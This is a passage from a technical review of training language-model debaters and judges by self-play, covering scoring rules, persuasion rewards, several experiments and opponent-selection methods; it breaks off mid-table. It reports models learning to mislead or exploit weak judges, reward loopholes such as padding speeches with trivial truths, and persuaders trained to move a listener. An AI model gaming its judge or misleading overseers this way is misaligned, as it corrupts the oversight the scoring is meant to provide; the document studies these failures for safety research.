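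Plain averaging assumes that position adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which cannot be true near 0 or 1. If the readings are 0.98 and 0.60, the plain average is 0.79, but averaging the log-odds, ln(r/(1−r)), and converting back gives 0.90. For readings of 0.65 and 0.45, both methods give about 0.55.

Judging every debate twice doubles the compute spent on judging. Randomizing the order takes less compute and removes the bias over many debates, but each score is still off by 0.10 in one direction or the other, and best-of-N tends to pick speeches that the order happened to favor. When all N candidates defend the same side, a developer can also put them in the same position so that the bias affects them equally. This selects the speech that works best from that position.

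Developers can swap the order in this way only if neither speech answers the other. If one speech is a reply, it makes no sense when the judge reads it first, so developers have to run the whole debate again with the speaking order reversed.

The direction of the bias varies, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side in second position, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that the first speaker had the advantage. In the 72 debates in the 2026 study where the researchers had not planted any other bias, judges picked the correct side 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. If each order occurred equally often, these judges sided with the first speaker about seven times in ten and were right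 just over half the time. Swapping the speaking order would remove the bias, but a debater could still learn little from such inaccurate verdicts.

### Scoring several qualities separately

A rubric replaces the single verdict with several scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InspireDebate*, built one called InspireScore, which has six parts, each between 0 and 1. A language model rates every round of a debate for emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance, and each part is the average over the rounds. The other two parts are fractions:

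fact authenticity = factual claims that a web search supports / all factual claims,

logical validity = conclusions that follow by formal inference / all conclusions.

For the first fraction, a language model splits the speeches into claims and checks each against search results. For the second, it translates the argument into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and tests whether each conclusion follows. The totals Wang and colleagues report equal the unweighted average of the six parts, so presentation makes up two thirds of the score.

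Small models were first fine-tuned on debates written by GPT-4o. They then debated themselves on 510 topics, and their higher- and lower-scoring speeches were paired as preference data for DPO. The models could search the web during debates. Llama 3.1 8B's InspireScore rose from 0.393 to 0.732. Most of the gain came from imitating GPT-4o, which brought the score to 0.598. DPO added 0.080, and web search supplied the rest. The same rubric was used to choose the training pairs and measure the result, so the human ratings are better evidence. They rose by about as much, from 0.383 to 0.737.

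The gains were uneven, however. Human raters scored the presentation of one model, Phi-3.5-mini, at 0.541 before training and 0.840 after, while its logical validity rose only from 0.494 to 0.512. An average score can obscure this difference, since a debater can raise it by becoming either more logical or more moving. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that improving one dimension can worsen another and that their method has no explicit way to resolve the conflict.

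Wang and colleagues also compared the rubric with the ratings of three experienced debaters, who scored both sides of 100 debates. InspireScore correlated with these ratings at 0.64, compared with 0.39 for Debatrix and 0.11 for GPT-4o. Among the rubric's parts, emotional appeal correlated most strongly with the human ratings (0.45) and fact authenticity least (0.23). Tuning a rubric to agree with people might therefore reduce the weight it gives to facts.

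Both fractions also have loopholes. A debater who makes three factual claims, one of them false, scores 0.67 for authenticity. Adding seven trivial truths to the speech raises the score to 0.90 without removing the false claim. Logical validity tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so an argument from absurd premises can score 1.

### Measuring a change of mind

Instead of rating the speech, a developer can measure its effect on a listener. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained a persuader against a second language model that starts out disagreeing with a claim Q. After each exchange the listener reports its agreement with Q on a scale from 0 to 4, and also its agreement with the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. The balanced score is

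S = 0.5 + (agreement with Q − agreement with the opposite) / 8.

If a listener gives Q a 1 and its opposite a 3, S is 0.25. If it gives both a 2 after the persuader's next turn, S rises to 0.5. The reward divides this rise by the largest rise possible, so the persuader gets 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. An equal rise from 0.75 to 1 gives a reward of 1.0, because Han and colleagues consider the final gains the hardest to make. When S falls, they divide the fall by the previous S, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.5.

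Han and colleagues also added small terms for correct formatting and penalties for repetition and length. The repetition penalty applies when more than 10% of the eight-token sequences in a turn have appeared in earlier turns, and the length penalty applies above 200 tokens. Each counts for a tenth of its nominal value. A turn of 300 tokens loses 0.05, the maximum length penalty, and a turn with 12% overlap loses 0.002, while moving the listener one step from S = 0.25 adds 0.17. With penalties this small, it isn't surprising that the persuader they trained without any extra help repeated itself more as training went on.

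ToMAP, whose name refers to theory of mind, also gives the persuader a forecast of the listener's objections. Before each turn, the persuader lists likely counterclaims, and a small classifier estimates how far the listener agrees with each. The table shows how far persuaders built on Qwen2.5-3B moved three listeners over a conversation, in percentage points of S averaged over three sets of topics. The persuaders trained only against Qwen2.5-7B.

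| Training of the persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes | 10.1 | 6.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with forecasts | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

The second row is close to one round of expert iteration. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the persuader on about 5,000 conversations in which the listener had moved at all towards the claim. The persuader improved only a little, but they ran a single round, and keeping every success is much less selective than best-of-N. Reinforcement learning helped much more against the training listener but made the persuader worse against Phi-4. A second persuader, built on Llama 3.2, improved against all three listeners, so the failure against Phi-4 was not inevitable. But it shows that a reward based on one listener can teach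 a model what moves that listener and little about persuasion in general.

Han and colleagues compared the listener's reports with the judgments of human readers, who inferred its final attitude correctly in 78 of 100 conversations. This supports the claim that the listener's reports match what it says in the conversation. The readers did not report whether the arguments had persuaded them, so the result isn't evidence that the arguments would persuade people.

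### Scoring the structure of the debate

ArgRank, the scorer for DebateGPT, relies only on which statements in a debate support or contradict which others, without judging whether a speech is good. Bricman and colleagues designed it from the view that a reasonable position is one that opponents cannot undermine. Under that criterion alone, an opponent could win by contradicting everything, so they also required each side to be coherent. The procedure has four steps.

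1. Treat every utterance in the debate as a node in a graph, and draw an arc from each node to every other.
2. Give each arc a weight for how strongly the first statement supports the second. A natural language inference model, which classifies pairs of sentences, returns one number E for entailment, one number C for contradiction and one for neither. Discard the last and compute w = e^E / (e^E + e^C). The weight is near 1 for support, near 0 for an attack and about 0.5 for a neutral relation.
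3. Run PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, on the graph. A statement ranks highly if highly ranked statements support it.
4. Average the ranks of each side's statements and rescale the averages so that they sum to 1.

In its standard form, PageRank finds ranks R that satisfy, for each of n statements i,

R(i) = (1 − d)/n + d · Σ R(j) · w(j→i) / (total weight of the arcs leaving j),

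where the sum runs over all other statements j, and d is usually 0.85. Each statement passes its own rank on to the others in proportion to the weights.

Suppose Anna and Ben make two statements each. Anna's statements support each other, with weight 0.9, while Ben's contradict each other, with weight 0.2. Every arc between the two sides has weight 0.1. Solving the equations gives each of Anna's statements a rank of 0.34 and each of Ben's 0.16, so Ben loses by 0.69 to 0.31 because he contradicted himself.

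But Anna would have done just as well by making one statement and then paraphrasing it, because paraphrases entail each other. Attacks are also weaker than they look, because they only direct support to other statements and take nothing away from their target. PageRank divides a statement's rank among the others, so a statement that contradicts all three others equally passes a third of its rank to each, exactly as if it supported all of them.

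To train DebateGPT, Bricman and colleagues generated random debate set-ups, varying the number of parties, rounds and neutral "facts" (statements that belong to no party but count in the graph). They also varied each party's goals. A party's reward was a weighted sum of everyone's ArgRank scores, with a weight near 1 on its own and near 0 on the others'. In their example, a party scores 0.8 and its rival 0.2, with weights of 1.1 and −0.3, so the reward is 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82. The negative weight rewards the party for lowering its rival's score. The developers put these goals in a header, and the model then generated the speeches for all parties. Utterances that failed simple checks of form got a reward of zero. After training on each batch of transcripts, the developers discarded it and generated a new one.

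Their own tests suggest that the problem begins with the arc weights. They gave the inference models 100 valid arguments and 100 fallacies that look similar. For example, if a dog barks whenever it detects an intruder, and it isn't barking, it is valid to conclude that it hasn't detected one. The matching fallacy uses the same rule to conclude that a dog that hasn't detected an intruder isn't barking, although it could be barking at something else. The smallest model scored a random valid argument above a random fallacy about 70% of the time. The largest, with 304 million parameters, did so about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When they recombined the same sentences into arguments of the same form that made less sense, such as one about a dog that barks only when there is no intruder, every model performed at chance. They concluded that the models' scores reflected how sensible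 an argument sounds rather than whether its conclusion follows.

ArgRank as a whole agreed with human verdicts barely more often than chance in a test on 35 debates that ChatGPT had written and three team members had judged. ASPIC+, a method from computational argumentation, agreed with the human verdicts in 80% of the same debates. It represents each argument as premises and rules, works out which arguments attack which, and accepts only those that survive. But two arguments often attack each other. If the BBC forecasts sun and CNN forecasts rain, neither forecast defeats the other until someone adds that the BBC is more reliable. In the test, a person translated every debate into this notation and supplied such preferences, so human judgement had settled many of the hard questions before the method ran. A graph of attacks can reproduce a verdict when a person builds it well, but an automatic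 scorer would have to translate the debate and supply the preferences itself.

### Opposing rewards

In a zero-sum debate, the two sides' rewards always add up to the same total. A judge's probability and raw ArgRank scores have this property automatically, but rubric scores do not. Two debaters who each give a polished speech can both score 0.8, and neither has much reason to point out the other's mistakes. A developer can make the debate zero-sum by rewarding each side with its own score minus the opponent's. Each debater then benefits from exposing the opponent's false claims, but also from making the opponent's true claims look false if the scorer is fooled.

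When the two sides have different jobs, opposing rewards can skew training if the developer subtracts the same average from both. Suppose one model proposes solutions, another criticises them, and the judge accepts eight proposals out of ten. The proposer gets 1 for each accepted proposal and the critic gets 1 for each rejected one, so the average reward is 0.8 for proposers, 0.2 for critics and 0.5 for both together. If the developer subtracts the joint average, the eight accepted proposals get +0.5 each and the two rejected ones get −0.5 each. The total is +3, so on balance training reinforces whatever proposers write. The total for the critics' speeches is −3, so on balance training discourages them, although the critics may have done well against mostly sound proposals.

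With a separate average for each role, an accepted proposal gets +0.2 and a rejected one −0.8. A successful criticism gets +0.8 and a failed one −0.2. Each role's rewards now sum to zero, and the rare events, bad proposals and successful criticisms, get the largest penalties and rewards. A joint average gives the same average policy gradient but adds a lot of noise in a real batch. As with easier and harder answers, ranking all the speeches together in expert iteration could leave the model with few examples of good criticism.

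### Checks that don't depend on taste

A program can check some properties of a speech without relying on anyone's opinion. When debaters argue about a text, for example, it can search the text for every quotation and give zero reward to a speech that contains an invented one. This check is easy to run and hard to cheat, but it covers only the quoted words. In the debate about the travelling family, both sides could quote the story accurately and still draw opposite conclusions. An accurate quotation can also mislead if the debater leaves out the sentence after it.

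If the correct answers are known, a developer can test the judge by measuring how often it picks the correct side, then retrain or replace an inaccurate judge before it does any damage. A developer could also discard every debate in which the wrong answer won. This would keep successful deceptions out of the training set, but the debater would see few good speeches for wrong answers and might become a weaker opponent for itself. Rewarding debaters for being right doesn't work when the experimenter assigns the answers, because it would only reward a lucky assignment. If the debaters choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal, a developer can reward correct ones directly, but only on questions whose answers are already known.

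Most motions that people debate have no correct answer to check a speech against. Software might verify the figures in a speech for legalising euthanasia and confirm that the laws it cites exist, but it can't determine how much a patient's freedom to choose should count against the risk of pressure from relatives. People who accept the same facts can weigh these differently and prefer different speeches, so on such motions the reward has to come from a person's judgement or a model's imitation of it.

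## Has training on self-generated debates produced better debaters?

Language models that train on their own debates win more debates, at least when the judges are language models. It is less clear whether the judges end up better informed. The experiments use questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about motions without a known answer.

### An early attempt at Anthropic

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions from QuALITY, again with a judge that could not read the story. Each debater wrote only an opening speech and never saw its opponent's, because models in earlier projects at the company had struggled to engage with opponents over several rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones for the judge.

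Radhakrishnan trained the debaters with PPO, using a reward based on the judge's logits. A logit is the raw score a language model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. If the judge's logit for answer A was 1.5 higher than for answer B, the debater defending A received a reward of 1.5 and the other received −1.5. That gap corresponds to a probability of about 82% for A.

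Later checkpoints won more debates than earlier ones. Best-of-N sampling raised their Elo ratings further, so the trained model could produce more convincing arguments than it typically did. Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought the debaters were getting better at finding evidence for their side.

The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but this came from training the judge, which learned from the correct answers while the debaters trained. Another judge, trained on the same answers without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%, which suggests that the main judge had become better at reading arguments. However, Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough to show one. Mismatches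 in skill mattered a great deal, because a strong debater with the wrong answer could often beat a weak one with the right answer, although the fully trained judge made this mistake less often.

### Preparing the judge and the debater

Arnesen and colleagues held the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, so any change in the judge's accuracy had to come from the debates. The questions came from QuALITY-HARD, the harder part of the QuALITY dataset. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had found most tempting.

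They first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, training it to predict the human judges' verdicts in 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier studies. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong. The fine-tuned judge stated its confidence as a percentage, but they instead used the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names as the next token, because these were better calibrated.

The debater also began with supervised fine-tuning, using 564 speeches by the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study and 2,010 speeches by GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model. The GPT-4-Turbo speeches came from the experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where each was selected as the best of 32 samples. Arnesen and colleagues mixed in 1,716 examples of ordinary instructions so that the debater would keep its ability to follow instructions.

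Wang and colleagues needed a supervised stage for a different reason. Safety training had made some open models refuse to argue for certain positions, and fine-tuning on examples written by GPT-4o got them to take part in the debate.

### Two versions of every speech

After the supervised stage, the debater of Arnesen and colleagues generated its own training data by a method they call branching rollouts.

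1. Choose one side of a debate as the target.
2. Sample two openings from the target and one from its opponent. This gives two versions of the debate, which differ only in the target's opening.
3. In each version, sample two replies from the target and one from its opponent. There are now four complete transcripts.
4. Have the judge read all four. A reply's score is the judge's confidence in the target's answer in the one transcript that contains it. An opening's score is the average over the two transcripts that contain it.

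Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two transcripts with one opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two with the other. The openings score 0.7 and 0.4, the average for each. Each debate yields three training pairs: the two openings, the two replies that follow the better opening, and the two that follow the worse one. Arnesen and colleagues used 1,252 questions and made each side the target in turn, which gave 7,512 pairs per iteration.

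Standard DPO uses only the information that one speech beat the other. Their version also uses the size of the difference. For two speeches y₀ and y₁ with scores r₀ and r₁, it sets a target probability that y₀ is the better one:

P = σ( γ·(r₀ − r₁) ).

The model's implied preference, P_θ, is the σ term of the standard DPO loss with y₀ and y₁ in place of y⁺ and y⁻.

Training minimises

L = H(P, P_θ) + α·L_SFT(y⁺),

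where H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when P_θ equals P, and L_SFT is the ordinary supervised loss on the higher-scoring speech, y⁺. For the debaters, Arnesen and colleagues set γ to 7, β to 0.5 and α to 0.005.

With these values, replies that score 0.8 and 0.6 have a target of 0.80. The cross-entropy is lowest when the ratio of the better reply's probability to the other's is about 16 times what it was in the reference model. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.50, the target is 0.52, and the model learns almost nothing from a difference that is probably noise. Standard DPO would set the target to 1 in both cases and keep increasing the ratio.

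They also tested whether the score should be the judge's confidence, its logarithm or its log-odds. A rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 with plain confidence, but about six times as much with log-odds. The logarithm gives extra weight to rises from very low confidence. After one iteration, the log-odds model won 76% of its debates against the supervised model, and the logarithm model won 79%. They won 71% and 67% against a model trained with standard DPO, which doesn't use a graded score, but only 42% and 41% against the model trained on plain confidence, so using a graded score made more difference than the choice of scale.

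### Starting again for the second iteration

Arnesen and colleagues ran two iterations. The model from the first iteration generated another 7,512 pairs. They combined these with the old pairs and trained the supervised model on all 15,024, rather than continuing to train the model from the first iteration. To save memory, they trained only adapters in both iterations, with a rank of 128 (the rank determines how many weights an adapter adds).

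Restarting from the supervised model reduces some of the risks of repeated training. If the second iteration had continued from the first model with only new pairs, the debater could have forgotten skills that its latest debates no longer exercised, and any damage to the weights in the first iteration would have carried over. Restarting with the accumulated data keeps the earlier pairs in the training set and produces the final model in a single training run from the supervised one. However, half of the pairs compare speeches by a weaker model, some of which the improved debater would never write. Each iteration also takes longer than the last because the dataset keeps growing.

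### What the trained debaters did differently

The fully trained debater had an implied win rate of 67% against an average opponent in the tournament of checkpoints, compared with 31% for the supervised model. It won 82.5% of its direct debates with the supervised model. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher, or about 17 of the 433 test questions, when it read debates between copies of the trained model than between copies of the supervised one. This gain is small, but training did not reward the debaters for helping the judge find the correct answer.

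Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way, and the consultants also became more convincing. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time after. The judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. In a separate experiment with only one speech per consultancy, accuracy tended to rise with the consultant's skill, but the trend could easily have been due to chance.

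The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the supervised model did. The trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that result was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotations from their first.

The debaters' skills also transferred better to a new judge. When a GPT-4o model that had not been fine-tuned judged the same models, the debaters' win rates correlated at 0.98 with those under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained with. However, both judges came from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that a debater could exploit equally well in each.

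The increase in quotation may explain much of the gain in accuracy. The judge knew the story only through quotations, so a debater who quoted twice as much showed it more of the story. Radhakrishnan found that the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training, and the judge in that experiment did no better with stronger debaters. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including the models, the training algorithm and the number of speeches, so this comparison can't establish the cause. But if quotation caused the gain, the gain might not carry over to tasks where the judge can read everything and still can't follow the reasoning.

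Arnesen and colleagues likewise caution that withholding a text from the judge may be a poor stand-in for a gap in reasoning ability. They tested only reading comprehension, and they don't rule out that stronger debaters would learn to confuse the judge.

### Did the debaters need to answer each other?

The judge might do better in debates because it hears both sides, can compare them directly, or sees the debaters expose each other's mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues tried to separate these effects with three forms of consultancy. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent, averaged over all checkpoints. The easier questions are the 66% for which the supervised debater chose the correct answer when it could pick which side to defend.

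| Format | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, in separate sessions | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers, side by side | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with replies | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

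Ensembled consultancy corrects for a judge that is too easily persuaded. Suppose the judge puts 80% on answer A after hearing its consultant and 70% on answer B after hearing the other. In single consultancy, it would believe whichever consultant it heard. Averaging the two sessions gives A (80% + 30%)/2 = 55%, so the judge narrowly favors A, the answer with the stronger case. This correction accounts for 4 points of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate, and reading the two cases side by side accounts for another 3.

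Only the remaining 2 points could come from seeing the opponent's speech, and even those may come from a difference in training. The speakers in double consultancy had trained as lone consultants, whereas the debaters had trained against an opponent who could make an unsupported claim look weak. Arnesen and colleagues also trained debaters to give just one speech, with no reply. Judges were as accurate with these debates as with the longer ones, so the researchers conclude that refutation made little difference. In the debate about the travelling family, both replies open by calling the opponent's case "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words, so the judge learns little from the complaint.

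The averages combine easier questions, where debate beats double consultancy by 0.3 points, with harder ones, where it does so by 3.7 points. Arnesen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both kinds of question, which is encouraging for using debate on problems that are hard for the debaters themselves.

### Debaters that choose their own answers

Training can't improve answers that the experimenter assigns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead let one side propose an answer, which brings their experiment closer to the 2018 proposal. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model rather than a person supplies the rewards.

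Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as both solver and critic at the same time, with one set of weights for both roles. The solver wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong, usually in no more than 50, 100 or 150 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that was never updated, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

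The solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% with the same judge but no critic. Rewarding the solver directly for correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a weak judge alone and training on correct answers. The critic had a larger effect later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one as the solver learned to mislead the judge. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability may matter more than the extra two points.

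Kenton and colleagues also told the solver in its prompt to give wrong answers. With the normal judge, the solver learned to disregard the instruction and became about as accurate as a solver that hadn't received it. This happened both with and without a critic, so it is stronger evidence that the reward can override the prompt than that debate has a special benefit.

To see whether each role was still improving, they matched solvers and critics from nearby checkpoints. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for only about the first 25%. To find out what was holding the critic back, they trained it on fixed solutions with the correct answers available. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Finding a mistake was evidently easier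 for this model than getting a weaker judge to recognise it.

Their results also qualify the finding that replies matter little. Letting the solver answer the critic did not help the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, adding the solver's reply raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply. A judge that can't work out the problem alone may depend more on the exchange between the debaters.

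*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) reports a similar improvement in solutions, based on a single run of each protocol, even though the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. So in debates of this kind, the solutions can improve while the arguments about them become less trustworthy.

### Training on arguments for other purposes

The Argunauts project on Hugging Face applied self-play fine-tuning to argument analysis. Its developer had fewer than 1,000 argument reconstructions to use as reference answers, so he split them into lines and asked the model to write the next line each time. Adding lines from software documentation brought the total to more than 5,000 exercises. The model attempted each one five times. The more attempts matched the reference, the more likely the program was to skip the exercise, so training concentrated on lines the model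 couldn't yet write.

The model improved on logical reasoning tests only by recovering ability it had lost in the supervised stage. On a test from the law school admission exam, the original Llama model scored 20.8, the supervised Argunauts model 3.9 and the self-play model 12.9. In a sample conversation, the developer asked the final model for an argument with one premise, and its conclusion repeated the premise. A model that could reconstruct arguments reliably might make a good debater or judge, but the project did not test its model in debates.

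Other researchers train models on disagreements to make them better at solving problems. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, shows it two of them, often with different answers, and rewards it for then reaching the correct answer. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) has a model answer a question, argue against its own answer and then rule on the objection. The rewards depend on the correct answer, with none for the objection itself, so the model learns to judge arguments but gets no direct training in making them. After this training, Qwen3-8B's final answer was correct 55.9% of the time across nine benchmarks, up from 50.0%. In a separate test against 17 challengers, it kept a correct answer despite a wrong objection 89% of the time, up from 53%, but it accepted a correct objection to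 a wrong answer only 53% of the time, down from 84%. The skills trained in these studies would be useful in a judge, but neither study measures whether the model became a more persuasive or more informative debater.

### Neither expert iteration nor a league

None of these experiments tests Bricman's suggestion directly. Arnesen and colleagues trained on pairs of winning and losing speeches, whereas expert iteration would have discarded the losing ones. The supervised term in their loss is a form of expert iteration with N = 2, but its weight is only 0.005. Choosing the better of two speeches also selects only weakly, since the winner outscores just two thirds of the model's speeches on average. Wang and colleagues used preference pairs too. Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning, as did Kenton and colleagues. No 2026 study found so far trains debaters by expert iteration alone.

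Indirect evidence about how well it might work is mixed. Best-of-N sampling still improved Radhakrishnan's debaters after reinforcement learning, so they could have learned more from another round of training on the selected speeches. A 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, which used best-of-N sampling as a substitute for debate training, was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's best arguments added little.

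The evidence for league training is even more indirect, because the debaters in these experiments trained against their current selves. Arnesen and colleagues had their checkpoints debate one another only to measure skill. The second iteration included data from the supervised model's debates, but those were against a copy of itself, and the final debater never trained against the supervised model. It still won 82.5% of their debates, so it had not lost the ability to beat that opponent during self-play, although two iterations left little time for that to happen.

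Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling, in which a model keeps finding strategies that beat its current opponent but lose to earlier opponents. They saw no clear sign of it. However, they matched checkpoints that were only about 5% of the training run apart, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

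## Why train against earlier versions, and how is the opponent chosen?

In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the learner. Irving and colleagues point out that this creates a natural curriculum. A debater that starts out random only has to beat another random debater, and as each side improves, the other's task gets harder. But self-play only rewards a debater for beating its current self, so it can improve against that opponent while getting worse against others, including earlier versions it used to beat.

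### How self-play can go in circles

In a hypothetical example, debaters use one of three styles. A quoter backs every point with several passages, a cross-examiner looks for misused quotations, and a storyteller gives one coherent account with few quotations. Quoters beat storytellers, who show little evidence. Cross-examiners beat quoters, who give them plenty to attack, but lose to storytellers, who give them few quotations to attack. In each pairing, the stronger style wins 70% of the time.

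When a storyteller debates itself, it gains by quoting more, so training turns it into a quoter. The quoter gains by attacking quotations and becomes a cross-examiner, which then gains by quoting less. After these three changes, the debater is a storyteller again. Each version beats the previous one 70% of the time, so a developer who compares each version only with the one before it would see steady progress. Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, quoted in Inverse, describe such an agent as "chasing its tail".

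Expert iteration can cause the same cycle gradually. Suppose half of a debater's speeches rely on quoting, a quarter on cross-examining and a quarter on storytelling. Against a copy of the same debater, quoting wins 50% of the time, cross-examining 55% and storytelling 45%. The three styles therefore make up 50%, 27.5% and 22.5% of the winning speeches. If fine-tuning reproduces those shares, cross-examining becomes more common, which later makes storytelling win more often, and the cycle continues.

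This update is a discrete version of the replicator dynamic, a standard model in evolutionary game theory in which successful strategies become more common. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Disc Game Dynamics* that in zero-sum games with a balanced mix of strategies, the replicator dynamic makes the mix circle the balance point without reaching it, and in discrete steps the mix moves away from that point. In the example, when each style's share is close to a third, a full cycle takes about 28 rounds, and the swings roughly double with each cycle. Harder selection would speed this up.

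Lechon-Alonso and colleagues also note that, for a broad class of learning rules in two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the strategies played over time approaches an equilibrium even if the current strategy never settles. A developer who stores old checkpoints keeps a sample of the strategies in that average.

Besides cycling, competitive self-play can lead to overfitting. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trained language models on a negotiation game and found large gains when the players' interests overlapped, but minimal gains when they were strictly opposed, because the models tended to overfit.

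### What Elo ratings hide

An Elo rating summarises a player's strength in one number, r. The predicted probability that player i beats player j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)).

In a tournament among the three styles, each wins 70% of its debates against one opponent and 30% against the other, or 50% overall. If all three have the same Elo rating, the predicted win rate is 50% for every pairing. Each style does 20 percentage points better than predicted against one opponent and 20 worse against the other, so the errors cancel and the ratings stay equal.

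*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives the exact condition for Elo to work. Convert each win probability P to log-odds, ln(P/(1−P)), and add them up around a loop of three players. Elo can reproduce the probabilities only if every such loop adds up to zero. Here, each win contributes 0.85 and the loop adds up to 2.54. The paper's remedy gives each player a short vector c as well as a rating. With two numbers per player, the predicted log-odds (now with ratings on the same scale) are

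rᵢ − rⱼ + (cᵢ₁cⱼ₂ − cᵢ₂cⱼ₁).

Placing the three styles evenly around a circle of radius 0.99 reproduces the 70%. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues call a game with this kind of circular advantage a disc game and show how to represent other symmetric zero-sum games as combinations of disc games.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that near-duplicate players further distort Elo ratings. This is a problem for debaters because neighbouring checkpoints from one training run may be very similar. In a tournament with eight storytellers, one quoter and one cross-examiner, the quoter wins 66% of its debates on average and the cross-examiner wins 34%. Elo rates the quoter much higher, even though the cross-examiner wins 70% of the debates between them.

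Nobody knows how common such cycles are in debate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites evidence of them among Go programs and in human chess. But *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are mostly transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A also tends to beat C. Elo can still mispredict results in a transitive game. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Elo predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but the true figure could be 95%.

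A round-robin tournament between checkpoints could help show whether debate produces loops, in which each checkpoint beats the next and the last beats the first. With 100 debates per pairing, the sum of the log-odds around a loop of three checkpoints has a standard error of a little under 0.4. If each checkpoint won 70% of its debates against the next, the sum would be 2.54, clearly above zero. With 55% wins, it would be only 0.60, which could be noise.

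### Playing against the whole history

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done, instead of only the latest move. In fictitious self-play, the learner trains against all of its past versions with equal probability. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of league training in the strategy game StarCraft II, explains that a developer can approximate this by drawing one past checkpoint per game. The opponent's weights don't change during the game, so the learner can treat the opponent as part of the environment, and ordinary training methods, including expert iteration, still work.

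Once the pool holds equal numbers of quoters, cross-examiners and storytellers, switching between styles no longer helps, because each style wins 50% of its debates against the pool. To win more often, the debater needs a skill that works against all three, such as choosing quotations that survive cross-examination.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if each new version is the best possible response to the earlier ones, the mixture of all versions converges to a Nash equilibrium. If the game is also symmetric, no opponent can beat the equilibrium mixture more than half the time. But a fine-tuned debater is only an approximate best response, and the guarantee applies to the mixture, while developers usually want to use the latest checkpoint.

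Choosing opponents with equal probability also wastes effort. In a pool of 50 checkpoints, the learner meets the newest one in only 2% of debates, and many of the other debates may be against opponents it already beats easily.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced prioritised fictitious self-play to spend games where they are most useful. If x is the learner's probability of beating a given opponent, the probability of choosing that opponent is

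f(x) / (sum of f over the whole pool).

They used two versions of f. The default, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, gives the most weight to the hardest opponents, and increasingly so as p grows. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), gives the most weight to opponents near the learner's level. The table shows how often each rule would choose each member of a pool of three.

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Equal probabilities | (1 − x)², hardest first | x(1 − x), closest match |
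|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 45% |
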